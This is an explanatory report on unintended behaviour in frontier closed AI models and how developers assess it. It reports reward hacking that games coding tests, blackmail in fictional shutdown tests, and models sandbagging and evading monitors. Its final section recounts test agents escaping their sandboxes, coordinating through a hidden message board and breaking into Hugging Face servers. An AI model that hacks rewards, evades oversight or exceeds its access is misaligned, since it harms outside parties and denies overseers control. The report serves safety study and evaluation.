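# Unintended and Unpredicted Behaviour in Frontier Closed AI Models, and How It Is Assessed

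## What it means for a model's behaviour to be unintended or unpredicted

A frontier model is one of the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models at a given time. The best known are language models, which take in text and often images, and produce text, computer code or commands to other software. Many frontier models are closed, meaning that the developer keeps the model's weights (the learned numbers that determine how it responds) on servers it controls, and everyone else uses the model through an app or a programming interface. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra are closed models. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, run and alter.

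Closed models sometimes do things their developers did not want, did not expect, or both. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that in July 2026 several OpenAI models under test got around the controls isolating them from the internet and broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. OpenAI had spent part of the preceding winter working out why its models kept mentioning goblins. The break-in was far more serious, but both cases raise the question of what a developer can know about a model before releasing it.

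### Making and serving a closed model

When an ordinary program misbehaves, a programmer can in principle trace the fault to a line of code and change it. A language model's code mostly describes how to pass numbers through a network, and it is much the same whether the model is polite or rude. The model's behaviour comes from its weights, the strengths of the connections between the network's units, which are learned in training rather than written by hand. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) explains that the developer feeds the network examples, and when the network makes mistakes, an algorithm adjusts these strengths so that it does better.

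For a language model, most of this work happens in pretraining, where the network learns to predict the next piece of text across a very large collection of documents. According to Bengio and colleagues, a run takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The result is a base model, which has learned a great deal but has no consistent way of using it. Developers then refine it in post-training. They may train it further on chosen examples, a step called supervised fine-tuning. They also use reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers, a scoring process rates them, and the training algorithm makes highly rated answers more likely. The ratings can come from human preferences or from an automatic check, such as whether code passes its tests. Developers typically alternate between training and testing until they are satisfied with the results.

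Reinforcement learning also teaches recent models to reason at length. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a model that learned this way to write a long chain of thought, the reasoning text a model produces before it answers or acts. A developer can read this text for signs of what the model is about to do.

Customers rarely use a model on its own. The developer places a system prompt, a set of standing instructions, before each conversation and adds filters that block certain requests or replies. It may also connect tools such as a web browser or a command line. A model that acts through tools over many steps is called an agent. These additions matter enough that Anthropic offers one model as two products. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that Fable has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology and is open to all users,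 while organisations must apply for access to Mythos. Users therefore see the combined behaviour of the model and everything the developer has added to it. A developer can rewrite a system prompt quickly, but changing the model's weights takes more training.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has called such systems "grown more than they are built", a remark that Carter Musheno takes up in *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a primer from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute. Having a model's weights doesn't make its behaviour easy to predict. OpenAI can inspect every weight in GPT-6 Astra, but the weights aren't labelled with what they do. It can also run the model on any prompt, but will then know only what happened on that prompt. People can type anything into these models, and the models' behaviour may shift when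 they have memory, tools, a role to play or some reason to suspect a test, so nobody can try every combination.

### Unintended and unpredicted behaviour

Behaviour is unintended when it departs from what the developer wanted, and unpredicted when the developer did not forecast its kind or frequency. A related term, misalignment, refers to a model's pursuit of something other than what its developer or user intended, though people use the term broadly. CSIS applies it both to a model that misses the point of a question about getting to a car wash and to one that lies to achieve some further goal. Neither case requires malice, and CSIS notes that current studies have not shown deployed frontier models to hold lasting malign objectives.

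Developers look for unwanted behaviour before release mainly through evaluation and red-teaming. An evaluation is a test, usually a set of prompts or tasks with a rule for scoring the responses. In red-teaming, people or other models try to provoke a failure, as an attacker would. The developer then publishes a system card, a report that accompanies the model and describes its tests and known faults. Once the model is in use, a monitor, which is a second model or program, can read the first one's reasoning or actions and flag suspect ones. OpenAI runs monitors for misalignment on all of GPT-6 Astra's tool-using work, inside the company and for customers.

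The table sorts four behaviours, three real and one hypothetical, by whether the developer wanted them and whether it knew of them before release.

| | Forecast before release | Not forecast before release |
|---|---|---|
| **Wanted or welcome** | GPT-6 Astra writes a chain of thought before answering, as OpenAI trained it to do. | Hypothetical: a customer finds that a model is good at some harmless, useful task that nobody at the developer had tried on it. |
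| **Unwanted** | GPT-6 Astra puts less incriminating information in its chain of thought than its predecessor did. OpenAI listed this in the system card. | GPT-5.1 mentions goblins far more often than earlier models. OpenAI noticed after the launch. |

OpenAI did not want Astra's reasoning to become less revealing. It describes keeping chains of thought useful for monitoring as a core goal of its research. But it reported the problem on the day of release, so anyone relying on a monitor was warned. Anthropic similarly reported weaknesses in some areas of child safety when it released Claude Mythos 5. It had largely addressed them by changing the system prompt of its claude.ai app, and left changes to the underlying training for later models. Finding a problem before release does not fix the model's weights, but it gives the developer time to work around the problem.

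OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes an increase in ChatGPT's use of the word "goblin" that no test had detected. After GPT-5.1 launched in November 2025, users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, and OpenAI began checking its verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen a few mentions of goblins asked colleagues to include the word, and they found that its use in ChatGPT had risen by 175%. OpenAI eventually traced the habit to a reward it had used in training an optional "Nerdy" personality, which produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of "goblin". Since there was no line of code to correct, OpenAI had to find the cause by comparing large numbers of outputs and checking which ones the reward had favoured.

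By then GPT-5.5 was already in training. Employees who tried it in Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, saw the same habit at once. The company added an instruction, quoted in The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*: "Never talk about goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons" or other creatures unless clearly relevant. The habit was therefore unintended in both models but a surprise only in the earlier one. Whether a behaviour counts as predicted depends on who was forecasting and by what date. The release date matters most to the public because before then the developer can still delay the model, restrict it or add a safeguard.

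The case also shows why the definition of "unpredicted" has to cover how often a behaviour occurs as well as what kind of behaviour it is. OpenAI had asked the Nerdy personality to be playful, and it concedes that a single "little goblin" might be harmless, even charming, but nobody had wanted or foreseen so many references to goblins.

### Four things one might try to predict

A developer may want to predict what a model will be able to do, in what ways it will misbehave, how often it will misbehave in a known way, or how it will reply to a particular message. These are separate forecasting problems, and success with one helps with the others much less than one might hope.

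*Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues, 2022), by researchers at Anthropic, gave an early account of the difficulty, which it called paradoxical. A model's overall loss, which measures how badly it predicts text across a broad collection, falls along a smooth curve known as a scaling law as developers add computing power, data and parameters (roughly, weights), but its specific abilities need not follow such a curve. Versions of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, with fewer than 6 billion parameters added three-digit numbers correctly less than 1% of the time. Accuracy was 8% at 13 billion parameters and 80% at 175 billion. DeepMind's Gopher model showed a similar pattern on a broad multiple-choice test of language understanding. Versions with fewer than 6 billion parameters scored below 30%, where guessing gives 25%, and the full version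 with 280 billion scored 60%. The paper compares this to weather, where a season's average is easier to forecast than a given day.

This evidence is limited because the curves were drawn after the fact and the tested sizes are far apart. GPT-3 had no version between 13 and 175 billion parameters, so the figures cannot show whether the ability to add appeared suddenly or improved steadily over that range. They do show that anyone extrapolating from the small versions would have badly underestimated the large one. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) still lists, among the limitations of its assessment, the possibility that relevant capabilities and propensities change suddenly with scale.

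A propensity is what a model tends to do, as opposed to what it can do, and the two can move in opposite directions. When OpenAI told GPT-6 Astra to evade its monitors, the model could deliberately underperform on tests without being detected, and could sometimes carry out sabotage tasks unnoticed. Yet in a simulation built from more than 54,000 of the company's own coding tasks, Astra drew roughly half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Anyone who had forecast rising capability and expected worse conduct as a result would have been right about the evasion but wrong about the flags. However, fewer flags are weaker evidence of good conduct in a model whose reasoning reveals less. OpenAI revised Astra's card six days after publication to stress that observing no failures does not establish that a model is reliable across settings.

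Listing the kinds of misbehaviour in advance is harder still, because an ability can go unnoticed until someone asks for it. Ganguli and colleagues demonstrated this with a use they considered objectionable, asking language models to predict from short descriptions which criminal defendants from a Florida county would reoffend. No one had built the models for this purpose. The largest, with 52 billion parameters, was right 63% of the time, close to the 66% of COMPAS, an algorithm designed to predict reoffending. When the description mentioned race, the model wrongly predicted reoffending 2.21 times as often for Black defendants as for white ones. COMPAS had a similar bias, with a ratio of 1.92.

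Some harms in the same paper were easier to anticipate. The toxicity of the text that Anthropic's models produced rose smoothly with model size, so a developer who measured it in small models could have expected more of it in large ones. Such measurements would not have helped a developer anticipate the harm involving the defendants, because a developer has to think of a harm before measuring it.

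In its risk report, Anthropic argues separately that the expected harm from known misalignment is low and that severe, pervasive misalignment that nobody has noticed is very unlikely. The second argument has to be less direct, so besides its own assessment of its models, Anthropic draws on experience with earlier models, on training processes that researchers deliberately designed to go wrong, and on a review of how it trained the models in question. This kind of confidence can weaken without any new measurement of the model. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1, it raised its estimate of catastrophic risk from misalignment from "very low" to "low", citing uncertainty from recent disclosures about incidents in cybersecurity evaluations.

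A developer can know that a model is capable of a misbehaviour without knowing how often it will occur. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, observe that most pre-release evaluations offer limited evidence about frequency in use, and often were not designed to provide it. OpenAI built one of its main test sets for Astra around conversations that earlier models had handled badly, and it warns that the error rates do not represent average traffic. Such a set is useful for comparing two models on hard cases. Similarly, a red-teamer who extracts one dangerous answer after a week of trying has shown that the failure is possible, but has learned almost nothing about how many ordinary users will encounter it.

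To estimate how often an unreleased model will misbehave, OpenAI replays past conversations using that model and counts what goes wrong, a method it calls deployment simulation. *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (OpenAI, 2026) evaluates the method on whether its list of misbehaviours missed anything important, whether it correctly predicted that a given misbehaviour would become more or less common, and how close it came to the actual rate. A forecast can do well on one of these measures and badly on another. Across several models in the GPT-5 series, the typical estimate was off by a factor of 1.5, so a true rate of 10 in 100,000 might be estimated as 15 or 6.67, and the worst errors were roughly ten times larger. Even accurate rates give no information about behaviours missing from the list. The one new kind of misalignment that OpenAI identified in this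 traffic was "calculator hacking", in which a model used its browser tool as a calculator and presented the action as a search. It was also the most frequent misbehaviour in GPT-5.1. OpenAI concluded that an open-ended search through simulated conversations, which doesn't rely on a fixed list, would have caught it before release.

Knowing exactly how often a model fails is not enough to predict which replies will be failures. At a rate of 10 in 100,000, ten million conversations would contain about a thousand failures. Someone who predicted "no failure" every time would be right in 99.99% of cases but would miss every failure. Many individual replies are easy to predict, such as the answer to a simple sum. But a model usually picks each next word partly at random from a range of likely ones, and an agent's later steps also depend on what a website or command returns. A developer can run the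 model to see its reply, but this is observation rather than prediction, and a second run may produce a different reply. Ganguli and colleagues asked an assistant built on a 52-billion-parameter model to say something offensive. It responded with a list of offences that other AI systems had supposedly committed, and got the details wrong.

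## How training produces behaviour nobody specified

A developer chooses a model's training data and how to score its answers, but has much less control over what the model learns from them. ChatGPT's habit of mentioning goblins came from a reward meant to encourage playfulness, and more dangerous habits can arise in the same way.

### Reward hacking

Reinforcement learning requires a score for every attempt, but the qualities developers want, such as code that is correct and easy to maintain, are hard to measure directly. Developers therefore score a proxy, something measurable that usually accompanies the quality they want. For code, the proxy is often whether a program passes tests. Reward hacking means scoring well on a task in a way its designers did not intend, and coding tests can allow several ways of doing this.

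Suppose a model has to write a program that finds the shortest route between two points on a map. It can write a working algorithm, or it can write a line that ends the test run early and signals success, so that the checker records a pass for a program that finds no routes.

In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (2026), Golechha, Black and Bloom of the UK government's AI Security Institute trained open-weight models on competition programming problems in an environment they had deliberately left vulnerable to three hacks. Each attempt earned 4 points for passing the tests and 1 point for setting out its reasoning in the required format. In a hypothetical set of ten attempts at a hard problem, all in the right format, seven honest attempts fail and score 1 each, two honest attempts succeed and score 5 each, and one attempt cheats by ending the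 tests early and also scores 5. The average is 2.2. This kind of training algorithm compares each attempt with the average for the same problem and makes the better ones more likely. The two real solutions and the hack are each 2.8 points above average, so training reinforces all three equally.

Over many problems, honest attempts in this example average only 1.9 points because most of them fail, while the hack scores 5 every time and works on any problem. If a problem is too hard for any honest attempt to succeed, the hack is the only attempt that scores above average, so it gets all the reinforcement.

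In one set of runs, Golechha and colleagues described the hacks in the system prompt and told the models not to use them. All four models still learned to use them at most settings of a penalty for drifting from the original model. In another set, the researchers left the hacks out of the prompt and first trained the models on about 70,000 invented documents describing them, such as blog posts and news articles. Both Olmo models then learned to hack, but OpenAI's two open-weight GPT-OSS models did not, although the rewards were the same. In some runs, the chain of thought worked through an honest solution but the submitted code contained a hack, which a monitor that read only the reasoning would have missed.

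A developer can remove the incentive for a hack by repairing the test, but only after someone notices the hack. Scores based on human approval are harder to repair because people sometimes rate flattery highly. This is one reason a 2025 update made OpenAI's GPT-4o sycophantic.

### Emergent misalignment

Developers need a model to generalise, that is, to apply what it learned in training to requests it has never seen. But any set of training examples is consistent with many lessons, and some are much broader than the one the developer intended.

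The best-known case comes from Jan Betley and colleagues, who reported it in 2025 and published a version in *Nature* in January 2026. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, each paired with a response containing a security flaw. Unexpectedly, the model also gave malicious answers to questions that had nothing to do with programming, an effect now known as emergent misalignment. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) describe the experiment and reproduce it at OpenAI in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*.

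The OpenAI group tested how far this went by fine-tuning models on data from eight further fields, including health, law and car maintenance. GPT-4o wrote 6,000 questions in each field, with a correct, an obviously wrong and a subtly wrong answer to each. The researchers then gave each model 44 prompts and counted an answer as misaligned if it showed malicious intent to harm or control people, or promoted something illegal or unethical. Fine-tuning on wrong answers from any one field produced broad misalignment, and fine-tuning on correct answers did not. When the researchers asked a model trained on bad car-maintenance advice for quick ways to make money, its suggestions included robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme. Subtly wrong answers produced slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong ones, and they are harder for people to catch when screening training data.

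Safety training did not prevent the effect. The researchers repeated the experiment on a version of GPT-4o that had never learned to refuse harmful requests. Before the fine-tuning, 7% of its answers counted as misaligned, all in a few narrow areas. Afterwards, it was as broadly misaligned as the fine-tuned ordinary version.

Wang and colleagues also tried reinforcement learning on o3-mini, a reasoning model, with a grader that rewarded inaccurate answers. This is a more demanding test because the model receives only a numerical score for each answer, with no examples of the bad behaviour. It became misaligned too. They infer that general misalignment is easy to trigger, perhaps because the network already contains a representation of it.

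To look for that representation, they used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a network's internal activity into many separate features. From 2.1 million features, they picked the thousand that had grown most active after the harmful fine-tuning. They then tested which of these affected behaviour, and ten stood out. The strongest corresponded to what they call a "toxic persona". Turning it up made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and turning it down suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models. OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025) says that a model picks up many types of character from its training text and can start to act like one of them. On this account, training on bad car advice makes the model more like a character who would give it, and such a character also gives bad advice about money. Some of the reasoning models' chains of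 thought mentioned a "bad boy" persona.

Researchers found the explanation only after they had seen the behaviour, but it has practical uses. The toxic feature sometimes became more active before their ordinary tests showed any misalignment, so it could serve as an early warning. The damage was also easy to undo, since training on about 200 harmless examples was enough to restore a model trained on insecure code.

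It is less clear how often ordinary training has this effect. The datasets in these experiments were deliberately and entirely incorrect. When Wang and colleagues mixed correct and incorrect data, the result depended on the proportion of incorrect data. When they trained a model that hacked its rewards on real coding tasks, they saw more deception and sabotage of oversight, but no broad misalignment. However, researchers at Anthropic reported in 2025 that models which learned to hack the company's own production training environments did become misaligned on unrelated tests.

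Golechha and colleagues partly reproduced Anthropic's result with open models. Their models learned to hack fairly reliably, but the wider misalignment was inconsistent. They trained one 7-billion-parameter Olmo model twice, changing only the random seed, a number that fixes the chance events in a run. On a test that offers the model an opportunity to frame a colleague, one copy misbehaved 65% of the time and the other 39%. Averaged over all the tests, the two scored 12.8% and 10.0%, and a comparison model that had no chance to hack had also drifted slightly towards misalignment. In another set of runs, the largest GPT-OSS model ended up with a lower misalignment score than its comparison model. The researchers had neither Claude's weights nor the details of Anthropic's training, so they could only guess at why their results differed from Anthropic's. The gap between the two seeds is still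 a problem for forecasters, because two training runs with the same data and rewards can produce noticeably different models.

### Bias, variance and long tasks

Even after training has fixed a model's weights, its behaviour varies, partly because it chooses its words with some randomness and partly because it responds to details of the prompt that look irrelevant. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4 in a fictional scenario where it could sabotage cancer research. It misbehaved much more often when the scenario gave the AI a randomly chosen name instead of "Claude". Such sensitivity to wording also makes the rate of very rare failures harder to estimate.

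Statisticians have a standard way to separate consistent errors from erratic ones:

error = bias² + variance

Here error is the average squared distance from the right answer, bias is the distance from the right answer to the model's average answer, and variance is the average squared distance of the model's answers from their own average. If the right answer is 10, a model that always answers 13 has a bias of 3 and no variance, so its error is 9. A model that answers 7 half the time and 13 the other half has no bias, but its variance is 9, so its error is also 9. Averaging many answers would remove almost all of the second model's error but none of the first's.

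In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) used this decomposition to study whether capable models fail by consistently pursuing the wrong thing or by pursuing nothing in particular, which they call being a "hot mess". They define error-incoherence as the share of a model's error that comes from variance, ranging from 0 for perfectly consistent mistakes to 1 for entirely inconsistent ones. They ran each model at least 30 times per question, varying the random seed and, on some tests, the worked examples in the prompt. For multiple-choice questions they used a version of the formula suited to probabilities, and for coding tasks they recorded which tests each attempt passed.

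Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the open-weight Qwen3 family became more incoherent as they reasoned for longer or took more actions. Harder questions take longer, so difficulty alone might explain this. To check, the researchers divided attempts at the same question into those longer and shorter than the median. The longer attempts were about as accurate as the shorter ones but considerably more incoherent.

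Larger Qwen3 models, up to 32 billion parameters, made more consistent errors on easy questions than smaller ones did. On the hardest questions, their errors were as incoherent as those of smaller models or more so, though this trend is noisy. Hägele and colleagues also trained small networks to imitate a procedure that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. Larger networks reduced bias faster than variance, meaning that they learned to aim for the lowest point before they learned to reach it reliably.

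When the researchers averaged several of o4-mini's answers to each science question, the variance fell in proportion to the number of answers and the bias stayed the same, as the formula implies. An agent acting in the world often can't average over repeated attempts, because actions such as sending an email take effect the first time. OpenAI, for example, could not rerun the break-in at Hugging Face to get a better outcome. Small random deviations can therefore build up from step to step.

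Hägele and colleagues conclude that advanced AI is more likely to cause failures resembling industrial accidents than to pursue a misaligned goal consistently. Their measurements support only part of this. Incoherence is a share of the error, so it can rise while a model makes fewer mistakes of every kind. The main tests also had known right answers and, in the researchers' view, no serious flaw in what they rewarded, so they were unlikely to reveal a model consistently pursuing the wrong goal. The researchers treat a badly specified reward as a source of bias, and expect that bias to dominate as capable models get better at doing what training rewards. For example, a model that has learned to exploit its reward by ending every test run early is coherent because it makes the same error each time, and averaging its attempts would not remove that error.

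Variance makes a single reply hard to predict, but a developer can estimate how often the model goes wrong by running the same prompt enough times. Bias makes the model err the same way each time, so the error is easy to predict once someone has tested the right situation, but the developer may have no hint of it before then.

### Predicting the effects of training data

Strange behaviour sometimes comes from a simple fault in the training data. According to *AI Safety at the Frontier*, a digest of research papers, Anthropic found before releasing Claude Opus 4.6 that the model sometimes replied in Russian for no apparent reason, and traced this to malformed fine-tuning data. By then the company had already trained the model. Inspecting a dataset and predicting its effects before training would be cheaper and safer.

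Reading the training data does not always reveal what a model will learn from it. In subliminal learning, one model picks up another's preferences from text that seems unrelated to them, such as lists of numbers. For *From Data to Behavior* (2026), Wang, Xu and colleagues, based mainly at Zhejiang University, built datasets designed to give models a fondness for pandas, New York City, Ronald Reagan or the United Kingdom. People and language models then removed any example that seemed related to the target. Neither a keyword search nor GPT-4o could detect the risk in the remaining examples.

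Their forecasting method uses the model as it stands before training. They run it on each training example and record its hidden state, the list of numbers that represents the text at a given layer of the network. Averaging these lists gives a kind of signature for the dataset. They then ask the untrained model a test question, such as what its favourite animal is, and add the signature to its internal activity while it answers:

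new activity = old activity + α × signature

The multiplier α sets the strength of the push. The forecast is the percentage of answers that name the target. The table compares the forecast with the result when the researchers fine-tuned Qwen3-14B, an open-weight model with 14 billion parameters.

| Target | Before training | Forecast | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panda | 13.4% | 25.8% | 30.0% |
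| United Kingdom | 5.4% | 13.0% | 11.2% |
| Ronald Reagan | 9.4% | 22.0% | 98.4% |
| New York City | 75.8% | 83.0% | 3.4% |

The first two forecasts are good. The third gets the direction right but is far too low, and a developer expecting 22% would be astonished by a model that nearly always names Reagan. The New York forecast gets the direction wrong. Fine-tuning on ordinary data with no hidden bias also cut the model's preference for New York, to 0.8%, so fine-tuning itself seems to have had an effect that the signature did not capture. Results on a larger model, Qwen2.5-32B, were also uneven. For pandas, the forecast was 23.2% and the actual figure was 63.4%.

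Even the good forecasts may overstate how well the method works. Wang, Xu and colleagues tried a range of values for α and reported the best result, but a developer could not pick the best value so easily before seeing the outcome. In one trial on the Reagan data, raising α from 2 to 3 cut the forecast from 21.4% to 3.2%, because too strong a push makes the model produce nonsense.

The researchers also trained Qwen3-14B on the insecure code from the emergent misalignment work. Before this training, the model gave unsafe responses to 40.75% of a set of adversarial prompts. Training on insecure code raised the rate to 45.4%, while training on secure code raised it to 47.85%. The method's forecast of about 45% for both was close, but the flaws in the code were evidently not what caused the increase in this small model.

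The method took roughly a fifth of the computing time of fine-tuning, and far less in some cases, so even a rough version could be useful for screening. So far Wang, Xu and colleagues have tested it only on open-weight models of 12 to 32 billion parameters, using datasets made up entirely of biased examples. A real dataset would mix a few harmful examples with many ordinary ones. The method also needs access to a model's internal activity, so only the developer could apply it to a closed model.

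### Whether good behaviour carries over

Good behaviour learned from narrow training might spread to other situations, as bad behaviour can. Developers depend on this, since they cannot train a model on every situation it will meet.

Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic studied how training produces unintended behaviour, starting with Claude 4 models that sometimes blackmailed an engineer in a fictional test to avoid being shut down. Other companies' models did the same. The researchers believe Anthropic's safety training left a gap because nearly all of it was chat without tools. When a model acted as an agent, they think, it fell back on what it had learned in pretraining about how AIs behave, much of which probably came from science fiction.

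As a remedy, the researchers fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 generated examples in which the AI faced similar dilemmas and declined to misbehave. Its average rate of misbehaviour in tests of blackmail, sabotage and framing someone for a crime fell only from 22% to 15%. When the examples also explained the ethical reasons for declining, the rate fell to about 3%, and a larger set of 85 million tokens (pieces of text) brought it to about 1%. Yet training on such dilemmas did not improve results on separate, broader audits. Kutasov and colleagues consider this training risky because it makes the test unreliable for detecting misalignment while doing little to reduce misalignment in general.

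A dataset that looked less relevant worked better. In it, the model advises a user facing an ethical dilemma, with no tools and no threat to the model itself. Training on 3 million tokens of this data matched the results of 85 million tokens of test-like examples, and the resulting model did better on the broader audit. Documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave, also helped when combined with stories about admirable AIs. In another experiment, this combination reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although the stories did not focus on blackmail. The benefit of this kind of training survived later reinforcement learning.

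In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents devise training methods to reduce ten known faults, including deception and sycophancy. The best methods also worked on a benchmark that the agents had not trained against, in longer conversations, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. However, researchers already knew how to measure these faults.

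Jack Lindsey of Anthropic is less hopeful, writing in *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) that alignment training often generalises poorly, and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Lindsey wrote seven months after Kutasov and colleagues, and could point to cases in which Claude and other AI systems had attacked real computer systems or tried to cover up forbidden actions.

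The two accounts are compatible. Kutasov and colleagues reported the best of many datasets, and their first attempt generalised poorly in the way Lindsey describes. They do not claim that their methods would stop a model from learning to hack rewards in an environment that encourages it. They also warn that Claude Opus 4.5's score of zero on the blackmail tests does not rule out harmful behaviour elsewhere.

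Their results also show that it is hard to predict a dataset's effect from its description. Claude drafted each response in the advice examples, then rewrote it to fit the constitution more closely. Without the rewriting step, the model trained on those examples misbehaved 19% of the time instead of about 1%, although the subject and format were the same. The researchers found this difference by training a model on each version and testing both. Lindsey hopes that interpretability, the study of what happens inside a network, will help developers anticipate such effects before training.

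## What frontier closed models have done that their developers did not expect

The reward hacks in the previous section happened inside experiments and at worst produced a misleading score. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the UK government's AI Security Institute each disclosed that models under test had attacked, or tried to attack, real computer systems belonging to outsiders. Over the same months, people using AI for ordinary work lost files because of it. The fullest public evidence concerns the attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI and outside investigators each published a technical report on that attack.

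### The Hugging Face incident

The attack began during a routine test. ExploitGym is a set of 898 tasks that measures whether a model can find and exploit a weakness in a piece of software. The model proves success by retrieving a hidden string of text called a flag. OpenAI runs the test to find out what safeguards a model will need before release. To see the most the model can do, OpenAI switches off some of the protections in customers' versions.

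OpenAI meant each agent to work alone in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer with no internet access. Agents could install software through a package service that OpenAI hosted internally. Most agents ran on a research model that was comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol and that OpenAI never intended to release. The rest ran on Sol. *The report into OpenAI's escaping models reveals a deeper problem* (Jackson and Ford, 2026) puts the research model's share at 95%.

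The agents got around these restrictions. They used the package service as a message board to share what they had found about their tasks and OpenAI's infrastructure. Some reached the internet and began searching other companies' systems for the test answers. According to OpenAI's technical report, between 11 and 13 July they ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, took credentials and limited internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. OpenAI found no effect on its own customers' data or products.

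OpenAI's staff saw parts of this activity long before they understood it. The table combines the dates in OpenAI's two accounts.

| Date (2026) | What the agents did | What OpenAI's staff saw or did |
|---|---|---|
| 8–13 May | During training, began leaving notes that asked other agents for missing files | Noticed nothing, as far as OpenAI has reported |
| Late May | Reached the internet | An internal team noticed message-board activity and forbidden internet access |
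| 26–27 June | Gained administrator access to the package service | Traced a security alert to an ExploitGym run; on-call staff advised that it need not stop |
| 4–7 July | Overloaded the package service until it failed | Took the service offline and rebuilt it, which wiped the board, then restarted cybersecurity tests |
| 8–13 July | Set up a new board, reached the internet again and broke into Hugging Face | Did not detect the attack |
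| 16–17 July | Continued to attack OpenAI's internal network | Asked Hugging Face, which had just announced a break-in, whether it affected OpenAI's data |
| 19–20 July | Gained administrator access to an OpenAI research cluster | Investigated an alert, stopped the tests and traced the Hugging Face break-in to OpenAI's own agents |

Almost eight weeks passed between the first sighting and the tracing. OpenAI says the leaders handling the July outage did not know about the message board or see why communication between agents mattered, although responders had identified the board about a week earlier. In July, staff treated the problem as a security issue. They removed credentials and closed off the weaknesses they had found, then restarted tests with models still inclined to look for others. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* acknowledges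 that the company first understood the whole incident mainly as a security issue, and only later as a case of models using misaligned strategies on hard tasks.

### The causes OpenAI identified

OpenAI blames four patterns of behaviour: reward hacking, persistence on tasks that seemed impossible, unauthorised communication, and agents adopting one another's goals.

The outside investigators were Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research and two people from the research organisation METR. Greenblatt (2026) reports that within four hours the reward-hacking agents had developed a cheat that worked across ExploitGym. They then spent days trying to get the scorer to accept it. Some had read the test's public paper and code, which describe a second check on whether the model found the flag by exploiting the intended weakness. In their reasoning text, they treated the flag alone as insufficient, so many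 kept attacking Hugging Face even though they had obtained a correct flag days before. OpenAI's version of the grader had no second check, so the extra effort did nothing for their scores.

A model's behaviour is harder to predict from its reward when the model is wrong about how it is scored. Someone who knew exactly how OpenAI scored the test would have expected the agents to stop once they had the flag, but the agents acted on a wrong guess about the scoring.

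Training had probably encouraged this sort of search. In one training task, an agent had to publish a post with a particular update time on a mock social media site, but the site offered no way to set one. The agent took control of the computer it was running on, changed the time and received a reward. OpenAI later reviewed the reasoning text from a training run behind the research model and found that such probing had become more common as the run went on. The model had also trained while the first message board was in use, before it took part in the July tests.

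The evidence for persistence is partly numerical. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, or 22%, yet 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board came from that group. Allowing for the sizes of the two groups, an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up:

(0.93 ÷ 198) ÷ (0.07 ÷ 700) ≈ 47

Agents were also more likely to find the board when they reasoned for longer. Hard tasks make for long runs, so these figures can't separate the effect of an impossible task from the effect of extra time. A record of failure also doesn't prove that all 198 tasks were impossible, although ExploitGym's creators had warned that some might be. Some of the training tasks in May were impossible as set. The agents' first notes date from tasks that depended on files they could not reach. OpenAI had not meant to create such tasks, and says that at the scale of its training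 runs it is difficult to ensure that every problem has an intended solution.

OpenAI had trained some models to work in teams, delegating parts of a task and exchanging messages through a dedicated tool. It believes this habit spread to agents without the tool. Typically, one agent left a file as a memory aid, another found it, and the second agent began to reason about using the same place for messages. If OpenAI is right, the message board came from a useful skill that generalised too far, much as the goblins came from a reward for playfulness.

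Agents could change one another's behaviour by exchanging messages. One agent paused after reasoning that it should not do unauthorised harm to real infrastructure. Another then posted "GO" on the board with a six-minute deadline, and the first treated this as authorisation and continued. Others refused to take part, and one left after calling the attack "clearly unethical" in its reasoning. When an agent on the board proposed emailing a dataset's owner through the exploited infrastructure to ask for access, another told it not to without explicit consent.

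Agents running on the same model therefore behaved very differently, as the work on variance in the previous section would suggest. When agents work alone, this variation limits the damage, because a reckless run does not affect a cautious one. A shared board removes that protection, because the least cautious agents can give the others both the tools and the apparent permission.

After the incident, OpenAI built a test of how often a model compromises infrastructure while working on ExploitGym. This rate could fall more than 100-fold when the model ran with ChatGPT's system prompt and surrounding software, which the July agents lacked. The result is good evidence that the set-up matters a great deal, but weaker evidence that the production set-up would have prevented the attack. If 20% of runs misbehaved without that set-up, a 100-fold drop would still leave 0.2%, or 20 in every 10,000,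 and one successful agent can help many others. OpenAI also already knew which behaviour to measure when it built the test. Its monitors for reasoning text, which already covered most internal coding work, had not been running on the July tests.

In its technical report, OpenAI calls the incident an "outlier scenario" that required a rare combination of impossible tasks, long persistence and messages from other agents. The report's timeline makes the combination look less rare. Agents created one message board in May and another in July, after OpenAI wiped the first. In late May, agents in an unrelated experiment also reached the internet and created a repository on Hugging Face without permission.

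### Attacks during other companies' tests

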